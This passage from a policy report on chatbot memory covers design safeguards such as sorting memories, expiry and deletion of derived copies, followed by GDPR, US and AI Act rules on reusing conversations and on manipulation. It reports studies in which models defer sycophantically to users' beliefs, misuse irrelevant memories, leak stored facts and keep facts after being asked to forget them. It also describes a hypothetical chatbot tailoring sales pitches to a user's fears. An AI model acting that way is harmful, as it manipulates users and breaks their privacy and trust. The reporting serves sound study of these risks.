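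The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to store something. One version used a rewriting model trained on examples, and the other put examples in the model's instructions. GPT-4o judged whether the original or the rewritten message attributed less to the user, and chose the rewritten message in 94.4% of cases for the trained version and 100% for the other. Two of the researchers made the same comparison and chose the rewritten message in 100% and 95.8% of cases.

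Dash and colleagues describe this as over 94% of rewritten messages preventing attribution. That claim is stronger than the test supports, because a message can reveal less than the original and still reveal a lot. The researchers also didn't send the rewritten messages to ChatGPT to check whether it stored fewer memories. ChatGPT sometimes treats a request as a fact about the user, so it might still conclude that someone who asks about quitting cannabis uses it.

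The researchers judged ChatGPT's answers to be just as useful for 87% to 91% of the rewritten messages. The method probably suits general questions best. The accountant could ask what people should consider before leaving accounting for teaching, but the answer would no longer address her fear of failure, even though she mentioned it so that the answer would.

### How often models misuse what they remember

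Other designs let the system store personal facts but limit which ones it can use in a reply. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested how often models use the wrong ones. They gave 18 models short lists of memories about invented users, each followed by a question:

- In 200 cases, some memories came from a part of the user's life that had no bearing on the question.
- In 200 cases, the question called for an objective answer, but the memories included the user's beliefs or self-image.
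- In 100 cases, the model needed at least one of the memories to answer well.

In the first two groups, each model answered each case three times and failed the case if another model judged that any reply misused a memory.

| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Failed to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
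| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail and gave each model three chances to fail. Companies have also released better models since. But the failures depended on the memories. When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, models used irrelevant ones between two and twelve times less often. Turning memory off also made the models substantially less sycophantic.

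Some of the worst results involved subjects that a ban on sensitive data would not cover. Memories about education and formative experiences intruded on health questions more than any other combination of memory and question topic did. Models deferred to users' beliefs most often on financial questions (98.6%) and least often on health (88.9%).

A model can also reveal a remembered fact to someone else. CIMemories (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tests for this. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the test gives the model over 100 facts about an invented person and a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. The model fails if it includes facts that don't belong, such as medical history in the loan application. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the facts at least once after 48 tasks. Special training kept this below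 5%. This is mainly a privacy problem, but a landlord who learns that a tenant is desperate to stay could use that in a negotiation.

### Separate memories for separate purposes

One possible remedy for problems caused by irrelevant memories is to sort them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a mild version of this on seven models, grouping memories under headings such as health, employment and finance but still giving the model all of them. When the sorting model could add its own headings, the share of cases in which models used irrelevant memories fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56%. The models also failed to use helpful memories slightly less often, in 20.7% of cases, down from 23.3%.

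Sycophancy fell only from 96.5% to about 95%. This makes sense because a user's belief about a subject is usually filed under that subject. Headings might keep the accountant's fear out of a reply about formulas, but they wouldn't stop the chatbot from agreeing that she should stay in accounting.

A stricter system gives the model only the memories that seem relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues did this by scoring how similar each memory was to the question. With a strict cutoff, the models stopped using irrelevant memories (down from 50% of cases), and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But they also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, compared with 20% before. When another model chose the memories instead, the effects were smaller. The use of irrelevant memories fell to 31%, failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy stayed about the same.

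Software can also enforce the separation. OpenAI describes a "project-only memory", available in its healthcare workspaces, for example, which lets chats refer to other chats in the same project but not to anything outside it. The user has to do the sorting, and some facts fit in several places. Hannoon and colleagues found that their headings worked worst for memories that span several subjects. A fear of failing at something new could reasonably belong under employment, education or personal matters, and if it is filed under education, it shares a heading with a spreadsheet course.

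### Barring memory from advertising and persuasion

A company could let its chatbot use memory to help people but not to sell to them. This would directly limit tailored persuasion, and the main downside for users would be less relevant ads. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats for ads, and OpenAI lets users turn off ads based on their past chats and memory.

The strength of the limit depends on how the company builds it. An ad-selection system can't use a profile it has no access to, but a model that has the profile may use it for selling even when instructed not to. Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructing models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful personalization. Instructions that they refined through automated trial and error struck a better balance.

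Persuasive tasks are also hard to define. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in nearly every reply they checked, so barring memory from all persuasive replies would amount to banning it. A narrower rule could block memory whenever the company, or someone paying it, has a stake in the user's choice. That would cover the spreadsheet course, but not career advice that drifts towards better-paid jobs because the user once mentioned money worries. It would also still let the company use whatever the person says in the current chat.

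### Automatic expiry

A system could delete each memory after a fixed time. The accountant asked about spreadsheets three weeks after mentioning her fear, so a one-week limit would have deleted the note by then, but a one-month limit would not. Expiry also removes outdated facts that nobody corrects. But it removes lasting facts, such as an allergy, unless the system exempts them or renews a memory when the user mentions it again. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) cites a design that renews memories in this way, modelled on how people forget.

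A chatbot can also retain a fact after losing access to the message that contained it. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a model could access only the last five messages of a conversation. The user had said in the first message that they lived in Paris. By the eighth message, the model could no longer access the first, but its reply still reflected the user's location because an earlier reply had mentioned it. Similarly, a chatbot that rewrites its summary every day could keep a year-old fact in a note dated yesterday. To prevent this, the system would have to record when the user first disclosed each fact and count the retention period from then.

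### Storage on the user's device

The company could keep the profile on the user's phone or computer instead of its own servers. This makes it harder for the company to analyse millions of profiles at once or combine them with advertising data, and less likely that a single breach would expose them all.

Storing a chatbot's notes about a user on the user's device doesn't prevent tailoring, because the chatbot can still read "afraid of failure" and emphasize a refund offer. If the main model runs on the company's servers, the device has to send the relevant notes with each question, and users have to trust the company not to keep them. If the model also runs on the device, the notes can stay there, but phones can run only fairly small models, which usually give worse answers. Users would also need a way to move their notes between devices, and might lose them if they lost their phone.

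### Seeing and correcting the profile

ChatGPT users can type corrections into the summary of what it remembers. They may also see a list of sources under a reply, such as a past chat or a connected email, but OpenAI says that this list, like the summary, may be incomplete. Another option, "Don't mention this again", reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. This may spare the user unwelcome reminders, but a sales pitch can still be built around the user's fear without mentioning it.

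Correcting a system's memory is most useful when a mistake would otherwise keep affecting replies. Loomba and Leong imagine someone with a gluten allergy asking for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system might conclude that the user is no longer allergic and use that conclusion in later recommendations until somebody notices.

Correcting a profile, however, could make a chatbot more persuasive, because a wrong profile can make it less persuasive than no profile at all. Correcting a false note still makes sense for people who want better answers, but those who mainly want to be influenced less might do better to delete it or even leave it in place.

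### What happens when someone deletes a chat

Deleting a chat sounds like the most complete safeguard, but the same information can exist in several places. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its page on memory describe different rules for each:

| Copy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| The chat | Disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days |
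| A saved memory created from the chat | Until the user deletes it separately |
| Logs of a deleted saved memory | Up to 30 days |
| Information remembered from past chats | Scheduled for deletion within 30 days if the user turns off "Reference chat history" |
| A file saved to the user's library | Until the user deletes it separately, and up to 30 more days in backups |

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for longer if security or the law requires it, or if it has already removed the link between the chat and the user's account. OpenAI states a backup period only for library files, in a passage about business accounts, so it is unclear how long chat backups last.

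OpenAI's 30-day period applies to logs of deleted memories, and to information from past chats after the user turns that feature off. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, instead reported that the memory summary built from a deleted chat can survive for 30 more days. A saved memory has no stated end date, so it can outlast its chat by much longer than that. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the memory and the chat, check for the fact in other chats and files, and disconnect any app that contains it.

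OpenAI may also train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. Deleting a chat doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Ohrimenko notes that developers can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, or adjust it to weaken the data's influence, which may leave some of the data recoverable. But a model trained on the accountant's chat probably couldn't connect her fear to her account, so a stored note would be much more practical for persuading her.

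A court can override a company's retention rules, so a promise to delete chats in 30 days is weaker protection than never storing them. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because it might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, but it did not put them back into ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's duty to keep saving newly deleted chats ended that September, but it still had to keep some of what it had already saved. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* still warns that "recent legal developments" may affect retention.

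### Why deleted facts come back

Even if a company deletes exactly what the user selected, the same information may survive in other text that the model wrote. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how this happens in common memory software. The software retrieves old memories, gives them to a model along with new messages, and stores what the model writes, so new memories are partly based on old ones. In one test, 2,795 messages produced 967 such memories. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of a database, in search indexes and in backups. One version of the memory software Mem0 copied the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

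Ohrimenko found that information could remain in several products after users tried to remove it. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again after a user had asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but still used it because it was in the chat. Gemini lets users delete single messages, but its replies still contained clues to what the deleted messages had said.

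Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model had available when it wrote each reply. If the user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply written with that message available, every reply written with those replies available, and so on. For example, if the user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the model has that message available when it writes messages 2, 4 and 8, deleting message 1 also deletes those three replies.

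If the model always had the whole conversation, this rule would delete almost everything that came later. DeLLM therefore gives the model at most the five most relevant earlier messages. On conversations between people, this lowered the question-answering accuracy of two small OpenAI models, from 84% to 79% for one and from 76% to 69% for the other. On a set of longer texts, it raised their accuracy, perhaps because they received less irrelevant material.

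To test deletion, Ohrimenko had the same two models learn facts about 100 invented people and then asked them to forget some. With ordinary memory, the models still correctly answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the facts they were asked to forget. With DeLLM, they correctly answered 2.5% of those questions and still answered essentially all questions about other facts. The ordinary system never deleted anything because it received the request as just another message. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's promise to forget, but it provides little evidence about whether delete buttons work.

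DeLLM also can't connect facts the user stated separately. If someone says they live in Paris and later mentions running by the Seine, deleting the first message leaves the second, which still hints at where they live. Deleting every message that resembles the first is a crude alternative. In a smaller test, one such setting reduced correct answers about the deleted facts to 9%, but it also reduced correct answers about other facts from 100% to 86%.

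*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system deletes an original record but keeps a summary based on it. The researchers gave a small Qwen model invented secret codes and compared it with an otherwise identical system that had never received them. After deletion, one direct question recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, and never from the comparison system. In another experiment, no complete copy of the code survived, but its parts and a public rule for combining them did. Three small models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the original record, they recovered nothing in the settings they tested.

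The main experiment made this easy because its summaries copied the original text and the system kept a perfect record of where everything came from. Real summaries paraphrase and combine many chats. A note that the accountant "values security" might be based on ten conversations, and it isn't clear whether the system should change the note when she deletes one.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Step it interrupts | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness | Evidence |
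|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chats or no memory | Storage | Tailoring to the current chat | Users repeat themselves | Measured for sycophancy |
| Approval before saving | Storage | Other uses of approved notes | Frequent questions | Reasoned |
| No sensitive subjects | Storage | Goals, fears and money worries | Loses facts such as allergies | Gaps measured in ChatGPT |
| Rewriting questions | Disclosure | Guesses based on the topic | Less personal advice | Measured on about 36 messages, but not for storage |
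| Separate memories | Tailoring | Flattery within a subject | Small with headings, large with strict filters | Measured |
| No use in advertising or persuasion | Tailoring | The current chat and unpaid advice | Less relevant ads | Reasoned |
| Automatic expiry | Storage | Recent facts and rewritten copies | Loses lasting facts | Reasoned |
| Storage on the user's device | Storage by the company | Tailoring by the chatbot | Weaker models or less convenience | Reasoned |
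| Viewing and correcting | Inference | Tailoring with a more accurate profile | Takes the user's time | Reasoned |
| Deleting derived copies too | Storage | Trained models and related facts | Sometimes less accurate answers | Measured for recall |

None of the effects described here as "measured" is an effect on persuasion. A model that no longer uses irrelevant memories might still persuade people just as well with relevant ones. Any claim that a design would make the accountant less likely to buy the course is therefore an inference, even where the evidence on privacy is good.

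The most promising combination is probably to separate memories by purpose and keep them away from any system that sells things. Together, these designs stop the tailoring in the spreadsheet case but still let the chatbot take her fear into account when she asks for career advice. Deleting derived copies would then matter mainly for people who regret a disclosure. This ranking is a judgment, since nobody has tested the designs against each other on real choices.

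### Whether limiting memory misses the point

Critics could object that limiting memory and retention addresses the wrong problem, because the largest known sources of persuasive power need no personal data. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much persuasion as giving it personal data. In the book experiment, chatbots without a user profile nearly tripled the share of people choosing sponsored books compared with a search page. A company that deleted every profile could still instruct its chatbot to push sponsored products.

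The objection holds for those experiments and is a good reason not to present memory limits as a general defence against persuasive AI. But the participants were already discussing the subject of the persuasion. Memory could matter more when the current chat reveals nothing useful for tailoring persuasion, such as when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula.

Even a small gain could be worth a lot to a company with a billion users. Memory limits can also reduce sycophancy, which could entrench people's views even when no one is trying to sell them anything.

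A company can limit the information its chatbot retains about a person, or limit what it instructs the chatbot to try to get that person to do. On current evidence, a company that wants to reduce persuasion quickly should start with the instructions.

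## Data protection law on keeping and reusing conversations

Companies decide what their chatbots remember, but European Union law limits their choices. Suppose the accountant lives in France. She tells the chatbot that she has panic attacks before presentations and wonders whether she has an anxiety disorder, and the chatbot saves a note of this. A month later, she asks for help planning a train journey. In its reply, the chatbot recommends a paid calming-exercise app whose maker pays the chatbot company for each sale.

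The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since 25 May 2018. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR regulates what a company does with personal data and has no rule specifically about persuasion. The company in this case has to justify each use of the data, which includes answering a question, keeping a note and using the note to sell an app.

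### A legal basis and a purpose

Three of the GDPR's six legal bases for using personal data could matter here. The person may consent, the company may need the data to perform its contract with her, or it may have a legitimate interest that her interests and rights don't outweigh.

The contract is a natural legal basis for answering her, since nobody can advise her about panic attacks without hearing about them. It is a weaker basis for memory, because people can switch off ChatGPT's memory and still use ChatGPT, which suggests that the service works without it. A company could still argue that memory is part of the service.

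The ruling most relevant to the sale is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), from July 2023. Germany's competition authority had forbidden Facebook to combine users' account data with data about their use of other websites and apps without their consent. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whose interpretations bind national courts, held that a company can rely on a contract to justify processing data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service. It also held that Meta's legitimate interests could not justify personalized advertising without consent, because users could not reasonably expect it, even on a free service.

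The case was about a social network, but its reasoning seems to fit a chatbot at least as well. Someone who describes her panic attacks to get advice has even less reason than a social network user to expect an advertisement. The company would therefore probably need her consent. That consent has to be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The Court also said in that ruling that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without losing the whole service, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version if necessary.

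Under the purpose limitation rule in the *General Data Protection Regulation*, a company must also collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not use the data later in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the original and new purposes are linked, the context in which it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Most of these factors count against the calming app. The accountant wanted advice, the note concerns her health, and the company earns money if she acts on it.

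A lot depends on how broadly the company described its original purpose. If that was "personalizing your experience", the company could argue that the recommendation serves the same purpose. But Europe's data protection authorities wrote in a joint opinion in 2013 that purposes such as improving users' experience are usually too vague without more detail. They were interpreting the law that the GDPR replaced, which had almost the same wording on purposes.

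### How much a company may keep, and for how long

Under the GDPR, a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimization) and may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no fixed time limits, so each company has to set its own retention periods and be able to defend them.

This is awkward for chatbot memory because nearly anything a user mentions might improve a future reply. A company whose purpose is "better replies" can argue that it needs to keep everything indefinitely. The Court of Justice limited a similar practice in advertising in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), usually called *Schrems v Meta*.

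Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, accepted Facebook's new terms in 2018. According to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024), he had to accept them to use the service, and then regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to related events. He also mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion.

The Court of Justice ruled that data minimization prevents a platform from using all the personal data it obtains to target ads, without limits on the data's age or type. As PPC Land reported, data minimization applies regardless of the legal basis for processing, so a company can't avoid it by obtaining consent. The court also ruled that a user's public statement about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to process other data about it, from outside the platform, to show him personalized ads.

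A chatbot company would have trouble complying with the ruling if it chose ads using every conversation a person had ever had and treated health information like any other information. The ruling also makes it hard to argue that someone who posts about her anxiety online has agreed to let advertisers use her private chats. But the Court set no time limit. A company could delete advertising data after a year, exclude health data, and still use a fear of failure that the accountant had mentioned three weeks earlier.

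### When an inference counts as health data

The accountant wondered whether she had an anxiety disorder, and the system might record that she has one. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. An inferred trait in a user's profile is therefore personal data.

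Health data is also special-category data, as is data about religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception here is explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not an exception. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that a company needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of these exceptions. Typing a question about panic attacks may not amount to explicit consent to storing the answer for later, let alone to using it to sell things.

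*Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), also known as *OT*, is the ruling on whether special-category data can be inferred from other data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing special-category data, because readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from it. Pinsent Masons' *EU court* describes the test as whether someone could reveal the sensitive fact through an "intellectual processing operation" such as comparison or deduction.

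A chat can contain health data without naming an illness. If someone asks about the side effects of a particular drug and then how to sleep with a racing heartbeat, a language model has enough information to make a good guess at the illness.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* extended this in two ways that matter for memory. The Court held that the ban can apply whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. So a false note that the accountant has an anxiety disorder could still be health data. The Court also held that when a company collects data in bulk without separating out the sensitive items, the ban covers the whole collection if even one item is sensitive.

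A full chat history often fits that description, as the sensitive entries in the ChatGPT audit suggest. Feeding whole histories into an advertising system would therefore be a large legal risk, which gives companies a reason to separate health from other topics.

Chatbots also confuse whose problem a user is describing. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the Court held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines contains health data about the customer, even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. A question about a friend's insulin might similarly count as health data about the person asking. If the chatbot correctly records that the question is about the friend, the company can't rely on the user's explicit consent, because the user can't give it on the friend's behalf.

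A broad reading of these rulings would make almost all personal data sensitive. A shopping list can suggest diabetes or a religion, and a good enough model might find hints of depression in a request for recipes. The Court has not had to decide how far this reasoning applies to language models. A sensible limit would depend on what the company's system can realistically deduce, or does deduce, but more data would then become sensitive as models improve.

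The accountant's fear of failure is personal data, but it is probably not health data unless something connects it to a mental health condition. The law protects it much less than information about the panic attacks, though a persuader might find it just as useful.

### What a user can demand

She can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, including the traits it has inferred. Dash and colleagues' participants used this right to obtain their ChatGPT memories. The company normally has a month to reply, and must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives them and how long it plans to keep them. A request is useful because the memory summary that ChatGPT shows its users may be incomplete, and leaving data out of the reply to a request can break the law. But the company doesn't have to tell her which note influenced a particular chatbot response. Even if she found out that it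 had recorded her panic attacks, she could still be unable to prove that this was why the chatbot recommended the app.

She can also have the company correct mistakes and, in many cases, erase her data, for example if it no longer needs the data or she withdraws the consent it relied on. The right covers the chat and any notes derived from it that still relate to her, though finding every copy is a technical problem. The company can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or must keep by law.

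Her right to object to direct marketing is stronger, because it has no exceptions. She doesn't need to give a reason, and the company must stop using her data for marketing, including any profiling connected with it. The GDPR doesn't define direct marketing, though. A paid recommendation that the system chose for her because of her panic attacks should count as direct marketing. Career advice that leans towards better-paid jobs because she mentioned money worries would not, if nobody is selling anything. She could object to that under a more general right if the company relies on legitimate interests to use her data, but it could refuse if it had compelling reasons.

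The GDPR's limits on automated decisions usually don't cover an offer that someone can ignore. People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with some exceptions, but only if a decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In guidelines from 2018, the data protection authorities wrote that targeted advertising normally falls short of this threshold but can reach it, depending partly on how intrusive the profiling is and whether it exploits a known vulnerability. Their example was someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans and falls further into debt. An offer of a cheap calming app is far from that, but an expensive retraining loan offered to someone the system has recorded as desperate to leave her job would be closer.

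### Enforcement against chatbot companies

Data protection authorities have not yet applied most of these rules to chatbots. Italy's authority, the Garante, has been the most active. In February 2023, it ordered the companion app Replika to suspend service in Italy, citing risks to children (Insurance Journal, 2025). It later fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million.

According to a summary on datepersonale.md, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, had not identified a legal basis for using people's data as of 2 February 2023. Its privacy policy was also deficient in several ways. Luka officially excluded minors but had no way of checking users' ages, and the checks it added later still had weaknesses. The European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"* shows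 that Luka also breached the principle of data minimization. The Garante announced a separate investigation into the legal bases for the underlying AI system, including its training.

The Replika decision establishes that a companion app has the same basic duties as any other service. It offers little guidance on memory or persuasion because Luka's failures were elementary. A company with a clear privacy policy and good age checks could avoid nearly all of those failures and still use the accountant's panic attacks to sell her an app.

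The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, after briefly banning ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The investigation began before ChatGPT could remember anything between chats. When a case takes two years, the authority may be ruling on a product that has since changed a great deal.

Guidance has a similar gap. The EDPB's main opinion on AI models, from December 2024, is largely about training, such as when developers can rely on legitimate interests to train on personal data. It sets no rules on what a chatbot may remember about its users. But the EDPB's ChatGPT task force concluded in a report seven months earlier that a company can't shift responsibility to users through a clause in its terms that makes them answerable for what they type. The accountant's choice to mention her panic attacks therefore doesn't relieve the company of its duties.

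### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. As of early December 2026, they had not agreed on a text, so the existing rules still applied.

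The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council draft that dropped this idea, along with changes to the structure of the rules on automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, this position keeps the existing definition. The choice of definition makes little difference to a chatbot's own memory, because the company knows whose account each note belongs to. It matters more when a company removes names from chats and passes the chats to someone else.

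The dispute over AI could directly affect chatbot memory. White describes the Council's text as clarifying the legal basis for using personal data in AI training, with safeguards. But Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI". On its reading, companies would not need consent, even for old chats. The Council added references to the right to object and the duty to have safeguards, but noyb points out that these would apply anyway.

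If noyb is right, a company could more easily defend keeping and reusing what the accountant said about her fear of failure. What she said about her panic attacks should still have more protection, because a legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban on using health data. However, the Council's position also includes new provisions on using sensitive data to train models. Because noyb is campaigning against the text, its description is not neutral.

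Parliament has to settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in Parliament had paused because of disagreements within the EPP, the largest group. The federation wants the reform to go further, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay.

### The United States

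The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as promising to keep health information private and then using it for advertising. In 2023, the online therapy service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of doing this with data it had sent to Facebook, Snapchat and others.

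If a chatbot company discloses in its privacy policy that it uses health conversations to recommend products, the FTC would find it much harder to prove deception. The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, but it would have to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Buying a calming app that works as described would probably not count as substantial injury.

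In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots. Its commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies, according to its announcement. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to answer questions going back to January 2022. Companies had to describe how they make money from each product, including by using, sharing or selling user data, and whether they had linked revenue to how much people use it. They also had to explain how they disclose paid recommendations and how their products use memories, chat history and requests for personalization.

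An outsider would need those facts to assess the accountant's case. But this kind of inquiry is a study and imposes no new duties on the companies. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet.

The states have gone further, and California's privacy law is the broadest. Californians can see, correct and delete the personal information a company holds about them, which explicitly includes inferences. They can also opt out of the sale of their data or its transfer to other companies for targeted advertising. That opt-out would probably not help the accountant if she lived there, because the chatbot company uses its own note to choose a product and doesn't need to send the note to the app's maker. Her right to limit the use of sensitive information, including health information, would be more likely to help, but she would have to know about it and use it. The law also requires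 uses of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, which resembles purpose limitation.

California's rules on automated decisions cover matters such as loans, housing, jobs, education and health care, but expressly exclude advertising. Companies will have to tell people about the systems they use for these decisions and often let them opt out.

Some narrower laws come closer to the case:

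| Law | In force | Bearing on remembered conversations |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | 2020, with major additions in 2023 | Rights over personal information, including inferences |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | March 2024 for most companies | Consent for uses of health data beyond the service requested, including inferred health data |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | May 2025 | Bars using what people type to choose or customize ads, except for the chatbot itself |
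| Updated federal children's privacy rule | June 2025 | Parents must opt in to targeted ads for under-13s, and companies face tighter retention limits |
| California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243) | January 2026 | Safety duties, but no general limit on memory |
| California's automated-decision rules | January 2026, with compliance due by January 2027 | None for advertising |

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, attracted the most attention. DLA Piper (2025) described it as the first state law to require specific safety protocols for companion chatbots, though New York was the first state to regulate them. The law requires, for example, a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but a company can comply fully and still keep whatever people tell its chatbot. The children's rule, which Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids'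 Safety* describes, limits retention, but only for children under 13.

Utah's law closely fits the situation in this section, since it bars a chatbot from using what someone types about her panic attacks to advertise something else. But it covers only chatbots that offer mental health support or appear to, so it probably doesn't cover a general assistant to which people mention the same problems in passing. Washington's law is more likely to apply to a general assistant, and it lets people sue.

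### Whether the existing rules are enough

There is quite a strong case that the GDPR already covers tailored persuasion when someone is selling something. The Court has ruled out the easiest legal bases for personalized advertising, health data need explicit consent, and anyone can stop direct marketing by objecting. The rules also seem to affect what companies do. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in ChatGPT in the European Economic Area, and Meta left the EU out when it began using AI chats to personalize ads. This pattern is hard to explain without the law, though it doesn't prove that the companies thought the practice would be illegal there.

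But the argument relies heavily on consent, and people often don't weigh privacy decisions carefully, as Spiekermann found with online shoppers. The accountant might agree to "more relevant suggestions" while thinking about restaurants, months before she mentions a panic attack. Her consent could be challenged as not specific enough, but someone would have to notice and complain. She is unlikely to, because the recommendation looks to her like a helpful coincidence.

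Authorities can inspect a company's systems without waiting for a complaint. To find this kind of use, they would need records of which memories the model had available when it wrote each reply, and ideally replies to the same question written without those memories, for comparison. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an authority could reasonably ask for such records. No authority appears to have made them a standard requirement for chatbot memory.

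Slanted advice is harder to address under data protection law. If the chatbot uses a note about money worries to give career advice, the company can say that it is using the data for the purpose the user provided them for. A regulator could argue that steering people with facts they disclosed in confidence breaches the GDPR's fairness principle. But good advisers also use what clients tell them to decide what to recommend. Data protection law has no developed test for when this becomes improper, which is partly why the EU also has rules on manipulation in its AI Act and on advertising in its Digital Services Act.

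Data protection law also doesn't cover persuasion that works without a profile, so a company could follow every rule in this section and still run a very persuasive chatbot. The privacy rules still matter because people have reasons not to want information about their panic attacks used in a sales pitch, even one that barely works.

In Europe, better enforcement would probably do more than new principles to stop the calming-app sale. In most of the United States, the sale may be lawful as long as the company discloses it. The simplest improvement there would be to extend Utah's advertising rule from mental health chatbots to any assistant in which people discuss their health. Anyone selling spreadsheet courses could still use the accountant's fear of failure, unless legislators applied the rule to everything people type.

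## Rules on manipulation, advertising and political targeting, and whether warnings work

Data protection law governs what a company does with information about the accountant, but other laws limit how it may try to influence her, whether or not it has that information. The broadest of these is the EU's AI Act, whose bans on harmful manipulation have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

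Many of the other rules mainly require companies to notify people, for example that they are talking to an AI or reading an advertisement. How much these notices protect people depends on their content.

### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the Act contains two relevant bans, one on harmful techniques, whoever the target is, and one that protects people in certain vulnerable groups. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets both. The guidelines date from February 2025 and are non-binding, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, but national authorities will probably give them a lot of weight.

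The ban on techniques has three main elements, and all of them must be present:

1. Technique. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Distortion. The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to. They appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
3. Harm. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

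The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers unintended effects. A chatbot that learned in training to exploit people's fears could therefore break the law even if its developer never intended this. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation, as long as the company took suitable precautions against significant harm.

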